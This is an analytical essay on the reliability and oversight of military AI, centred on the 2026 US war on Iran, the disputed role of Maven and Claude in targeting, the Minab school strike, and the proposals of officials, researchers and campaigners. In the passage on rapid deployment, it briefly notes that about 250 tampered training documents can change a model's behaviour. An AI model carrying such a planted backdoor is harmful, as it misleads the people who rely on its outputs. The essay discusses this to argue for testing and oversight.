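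Results from 2026 contradict both papers' claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. By July, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Nobody had known the answer, so it could not have been in the training data. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

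That ease of checking also means that success in mathematics is weak evidence of reliability in war. A mathematician can discard a hundred wrong answers and keep the one that passes, but an officer looking at a name and a score often has no quick way to find out whether the person is a fighter.

### AI in the 2026 war on Iran

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest recent test of these criticisms. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

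Accounts conflict on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did. Air Force Times reported that Claude ranked targets within Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes, and The Decoder reported in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, for *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists. An assessor would need to know whether Claude proposed targets or only ranked those that someone else had proposed.

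None of this shows that AI caused a particular death. The most disputed case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, where US missiles killed more than 150 people on the first day of the war, at least 123 of them children. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had attributed the strike to outdated data. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door, and Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency information.

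People had chances to catch the mistake. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military missed the note and its systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised. CNN's sources said officials ignored repeated warnings, displayed on the targeting platform, to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

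AI's contribution is less certain. In Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed humans. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. Erfan (2026) relayed those findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that goes well beyond them. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

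These accounts could all be true. Maven may have recommended the site because of an old record, and an officer may have approved it without checking. Analysts working without AI could have made the same mistake from that record, so Minab is weak evidence that AI targets less accurately than people. It is better evidence for Khlaaf's point about safety engineering. The Pentagon's standard ranks warnings among the weaker remedies, and CNN's sources say officials ignored the warnings they had. A platform that held back every target until someone examined a recent image would have been a stronger safeguard.

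Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This may well help, because software could compare thousands of old records with new satellite images faster than people can. But the software needs the same kind of testing as a targeting tool, starting with how many schools it misses.

Such tests would be easier if the military recorded where it used AI. A US air strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Without that record, nobody can work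 out how often AI-assisted strikes kill the wrong person, or whether they do so less often than other strikes.

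## How have governments, researchers and campaigners answered?

Journalists have taken up Khlaaf's argument. The AI Now Institute lists a BBC News appearance on military AI in December 2026, and articles in *Nature* and *WIRED* that featured her that autumn. In *Nature*, she said that AI's unreliability in life-or-death settings worried her far more than the idea that it might wipe out humanity, which she called "fear-mongering". The coverage has given her a large audience, but it isn't an engineering review of her work, and an institute's list of its own press is unlikely to include criticism.

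Officials, researchers and campaigners have also taken positions on Khlaaf's question of whether armed forces should use AI before anyone has shown it to be safe. They differ from her mostly over how much proof to demand and what to do until there is enough.

### Speed first

The US government prioritizes speed. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but did not define alignment.

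A serious argument supports this. A safety threshold for a targeting tool covers the people the tool helps to kill by mistake, but not soldiers who die because an enemy with faster software found them first, or civilians who die because a war lasts longer. Someone who expects those losses to be large can accept everything Khlaaf says about error rates and still want the tool now. The department also expects to learn by using AI. It wants operators' feedback "within days not years", and no test range can reproduce everything that happens in a war.

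The department disputes Khlaaf's standard and proposed moratorium more than her facts. But its argument depends on how much a particular tool shortens a war or protects soldiers, and the strategy contains no estimate of either. Feedback from the field is also least reliable about the errors that matter most, because an army that kills a civilian by mistake may never find out.

The strategy loosens the department's own rules. It calls for eliminating "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the department sees testing itself as an obstacle, though "blockers" could also mean obstacles to getting tests done. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute. These presumably include the system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, which is the department's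 own document, but the strategy does not mention it.

Another instruction, to put the latest commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release, conflicts with the testing that safety engineers would want. The department makes meeting this deadline a primary criterion for buying models. The checks on the invented targeting tool needed 2,995 failure-free trials to show that they met their limit, and testers might have to start again with a new model. To finish within the month, they would have to run about 100 trials a day, each with a known answer. The department could keep an older, tested model in its targeting tools and use the new one for paperwork, but the strategy doesn't distinguish between these uses.

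Each new model may also bring new training data that somebody has tampered with, and thirty days is a short time to look for the effects. In *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare*, a PBS interview broadcast in March 2026, Khlaaf cited Anthropic's admission that about 250 altered documents are enough to change a model's behaviour.

The department will track how quickly it deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The public strategy does not require a count of wrong targets, though a measure of "mission impact" could include one.

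The war on Iran has tested the case for speed. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials also said the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do.

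The stalemate shows that the number of targets struck is a poor measure of the benefit that is supposed to justify the risk. It does not prove that speed was a mistake, since a slower campaign might have gone no better. The number of targets also affects the risk, because a 1% error rate across 13,000 targets would mean 130 wrong strikes in a month.

Khlaaf told PBS that companies are selling speed as a strategic advantage, and that combining it with low accuracy could produce a "high tech version of carpet bombing". She also argued in military terms that an army gains nothing from equipment that fails or from missiles fired at civilians. She thinks defence standards require high reliability partly for that reason, and sees them as a source of military strength. That is a good answer to anyone who treats safety and effectiveness as opposites, but it doesn't settle what to do with a tool that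 makes an army both faster and somewhat less accurate.

### Human approval and company red lines

Officials usually give assurances that people stay in charge. In a March 2026 video that DefenseScoop quoted, Admiral Cooper promised that humans would make the final decisions, then said that AI could turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". At a Pentagon briefing in April, he said that "humans are always in the loop", according to Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

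The two claims are compatible. If software cuts a three-hour search to a minute, an officer could spend some of the time saved checking the result. But a commander can also use it to order more strikes, and Cooper did not say how long his officers spend on each decision or how many recommendations they reject.

Khlaaf points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation without checking it against other sources. She told PBS that decades of research support the existence of this bias, and that people show it even when the law requires them to check. Operators are especially prone to it when they have only a few minutes and their software makes it hard to trace where a recommendation came from. She concluded that a "human in the loop" is usually not a meaningful solution, and that the distinction between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon may be superficial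 in practice.

A recent case gives her some support. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts a CNN report that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship during the Iran war because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from an "entirely false" intelligence report that an analyst had written with AI's help. Military aircraft were in the air when somebody discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

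CNN did not establish how the analyst used AI or how the mistake was discovered. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers neglected their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from. People believed the false report for a dangerously long time, but someone stopped the operation before it did any harm.

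A tool can cause automation bias without making decisions worse overall. Keating notes that total errors tend to fall as systems become more automated, even though people account for a larger share of those that remain. A targeting tool should be judged by how many wrong names get past both the software and the officer. Khlaaf is right that the mere presence of a human proves little, but whether the human check works should be tested in each unit.

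According to Scientific American, Anthropic drew two "red lines" for the Pentagon's use of its models, ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War objects to such limits, and its strategy calls for models free from usage policies that restrict lawful military applications. The strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

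Khlaaf thinks Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons misses the problem. She told PBS that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support. Her conclusion follows if the people reviewing a model's output approve nearly everything, but a careful reviewer could catch enough mistakes to make the model usable. Anthropic would therefore need evidence about how reviewers perform to defend the distinction. Her argument does not apply to the red line on surveillance, because even a perfectly accurate model could violate people's privacy.

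*The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026) is more sympathetic to the company and finds that its concerns closely match existing duties under international humanitarian law. Even so, a company's terms of service are an odd place to settle how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West want democratic bodies to decide that. Anthropic's approach leaves the decision to a supplier, while the department's contract clause lets the military do anything existing law does not forbid.

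Khlaaf also objects to suppliers "grading their own homework". She told PBS that companies offer to install a system and then evaluate it themselves, on the grounds that nobody else understands it. She believes this is replacing the independent verification that armed forces used to carry out when they bought equipment. In a September article in *Nature*, she also called for outside oversight of AI companies in general.

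Even if every company is honest, the supplier has a conflict of interest because it chooses which tests to run and when to stop. The department's strategy has one provision that might help, which requires AI systems to have documented, open interfaces so that other firms can replace parts without the main contractor's support. The aim is to swap components quickly, but outside testers could use the same interfaces.

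### Deploying with limits

A third group wants armed forces to use AI now, within limits that depend on the risk. Its best-known military advocate is Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who was the first director of both Project Maven and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Shanahan sorts military AI into five levels. He built on a model by the retired Indian general R.S. Panwar, which participants in unofficial talks between several countries had refined.

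| Level | What it covers | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons that pose excessive risk, such as AI that replaces human judgement over launching a nuclear weapon | A temporary or permanent ban on use, or even on development |
| 2 | High-risk weapons, such as a self-contained lethal weapon that is fully autonomous | Rigorous TEVV and the stricter set of safeguards |
| 3 | Medium-risk weapons, normally including purely defensive autonomous ones | Rigorous TEVV and less strict safeguards |
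| 4 | Critical decision-support systems, such as generative AI that plans attacks | Thorough TEVV, perhaps with more tolerance for risk than for weapons |
| 5 | Non-critical decision-support systems, such as finance software | Enough TEVV for a negligible risk |

Shanahan disputes Khlaaf's facts most directly. He thinks the loudest critics of military AI tend to know least about how the Pentagon develops weapons. He says a weapon goes through legal reviews, simulations, operational tests, exercises and limited deployments before it enters general service, and AI "does not get a 'bye'". A further directive requires senior leaders to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

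Shanahan has first-hand knowledge that outside critics lack, but he retired in 2020 and wrote before the department created a board to waive its own requirements. His account also concerns weapons, and an army might not classify software that only recommends targets as a weapon. He acknowledges that he could find no formal system for managing the risks of military AI, in the United States or anywhere else, which is close to Khlaaf's complaint.

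Khlaaf would have the most reason to object to level 4, which would include Lavender and the Maven Smart System. Shanahan allows that the tolerance for risk might be higher at this level than for weapons, but he does not explain why. One possible reason is that a person makes the final decision. If that person approves almost every recommendation, however, the software is in effect choosing the targets and should meet the requirements for a weapon. A better framework would set a system's level by measuring how well people check its recommendations.

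Like a moratorium, Shanahan's remedy requires evidence before a dangerous system enters service. But a moratorium prohibits the system until somebody else accepts the evidence, while Shanahan lets armed forces judge their own evidence and describes the framework as a form of voluntary self-regulation.

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) address commanders who already have a decision-support system. They argue that using one responsibly depends on understanding what machine learning can and cannot do, and they recommend practical ways to reduce the risks. This fits Khlaaf's view that safety depends on how a system is used, since a commander can avoid using a tool for jobs it does badly. But a commander cannot find a hidden flaw in a model by using it sensibly. Any precautions that consist of procedures and training also fall into the category that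 the Pentagon's safety standard ranks last among ways to reduce risk.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* stresses that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They can do this only if the software shows them the evidence behind the recommendation.

Probasco has since argued for wider use. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report that the Maven Smart System performed poorly in its first experiment in 2020, but had 20,000 active users by 2025 and licences at every US combatant command by early 2026. They propose similar software for supplying artillery units with ammunition and for planning air operations, which now takes 72 hours.

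These examples show what militaries would lose under a moratorium on all military AI. Software that helps deliver shells on time doesn't select targets, although a mistake could leave soldiers under attack without ammunition. Air planning is closer to Khlaaf's concerns, because it includes nominating targets and matching weapons to them.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that both uses would bring new risks. They want teams at the combatant commands to help with evaluation, and recommend putting the tools into command centres during real operations so that users and engineers can learn from them. Safety engineers also test systems in live operations, but only after earlier tests have given them reason to expect success. Khlaaf told PBS about an Air Force targeting model that its users believed was 90% accurate but that was 25% accurate in practice. That gap is a strong reason to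 test such models under realistic conditions before using them to choose bombing targets.

### Binding rules

Other researchers accept that armed forces will use AI but want the law to set the conditions. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues find that no binding standards govern how countries design, validate or deploy military AI. Most of the team work at Harvard, and Lushenko is at the US Army War College.

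They propose extra oversight for any system that meets two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. Second, it must help decide on the use of lethal force, or advise on it, with some degree of autonomy. Having a human in the loop would not exempt a system, so the criteria could cover a tool like Lavender. Definitions that require "full autonomy" leave out most of the systems armies already use.

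Simmons-Edler and colleagues share Khlaaf's worries about reliability but have less faith in existing standards. They argue that current certification procedures were designed for conventional systems and offer little guidance on how to measure AI. For example, a weapon might be trained on data from many climates but validated only in temperate Europe. Engineers may then adjust it to do well in Europe without noticing that they have made it worse elsewhere.

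Safety engineers' established method would expose that mistake, because a tropical deployment would count as a different use. But the method does not specify how many climates to sample or how to recognise a place unlike any in the training data, so regulators would need new technical rules for both.

By July 2026, US senators were moving to regulate and restrict the Pentagon's development and use of AI. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the effort in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* but found important gaps in how it would protect civilians. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

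Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Legislation would matter more now than it did a year ago, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. It could not waive a testing duty that Congress wrote into law.

Britain is having a similar debate while it spends heavily. Its new Defence Investment Plan allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, according to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026). In August, Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

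Cole and Wilkinson support the ambition but want mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces use AI. They warn that rapid investment could otherwise undermine the security it is meant to provide. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. Testing would be especially useful for models trained on Ukrainian data, since models that work on the front line there might not work in another war. But mandatory testing may be hard to enforce, because Britain depends on American technology and would need foreign suppliers to give its testers access.

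Neither proposal requires Britain to stop using AI while it writes the rules, which is the main difference from Khlaaf's moratorium. This leaves the public exposed to whatever AI the armed forces deploy in the meantime.

International rules are further away. Countries have spent about a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and Opinio Juris noted that they were due to debate draft language again in March 2026. CNAS's *Time to Act* (2023) suggested a more modest start: working with both allies and adversaries on testing. It gave the example of an Indian missile that landed in Pakistan by accident in 2022. Even rivals share an interest in preventing such accidents, though they have reasons not to show each other how their targeting software works.

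### Keeping AI out of the kill chain

In June 2026, organisations and individuals called for technology companies and states to stop supplying AI for any part of the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Their demand, made in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, covers decision-support systems, remote biometric surveillance and large language models. They also want companies to refuse contracts for other AI products if the companies cannot meaningfully prevent or reduce the risk of contributing to violations of international law.

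The signatories share Khlaaf's alarm about how armies use these tools, but they object to the speed and scale of the killing as well as the mistakes. Suppose a tool identified fighters perfectly, and an army used it to strike 1,000 of them instead of 100. If each strike killed one bystander on average, civilian deaths would rise from 100 to 1,000 without any error by the software. The army's lawyers and commanders would also have to judge ten times as often whether the expected harm was excessive. Even a flawless safety case for the tool could leave both problems unaddressed.

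The signatories go further than Khlaaf in one respect. Khlaaf's moratorium would end when the evidence is good enough, but the signatories name no evidence that would satisfy them. They do leave some room for a future technical or procedural fix by saying that none "currently" works. They also ask for less than AI Now's post, which supported a moratorium on military uses in general, because they would halt AI only in the kill chain.

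The objection to scale is strong, but it does not apply only to AI. An army could strike ten times as many people by hiring more analysts, and a limit on expected civilian deaths or a minimum time for legal review would address the problem whatever tools the army used. A complete ban would also rule out software that checks whether a building on an old target list has become a school. Campaigners could reply that armies under pressure loosen such limits, as commanders reportedly did in Gaza, and that a ban is harder to weaken.

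An advantage of asking companies to withhold their products is that they can do so without waiting for a treaty. But one company's refusal may achieve little if its competitors are willing to sell. Scientific American reported that while Anthropic was holding to its red lines, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for use on the Pentagon's unclassified systems.
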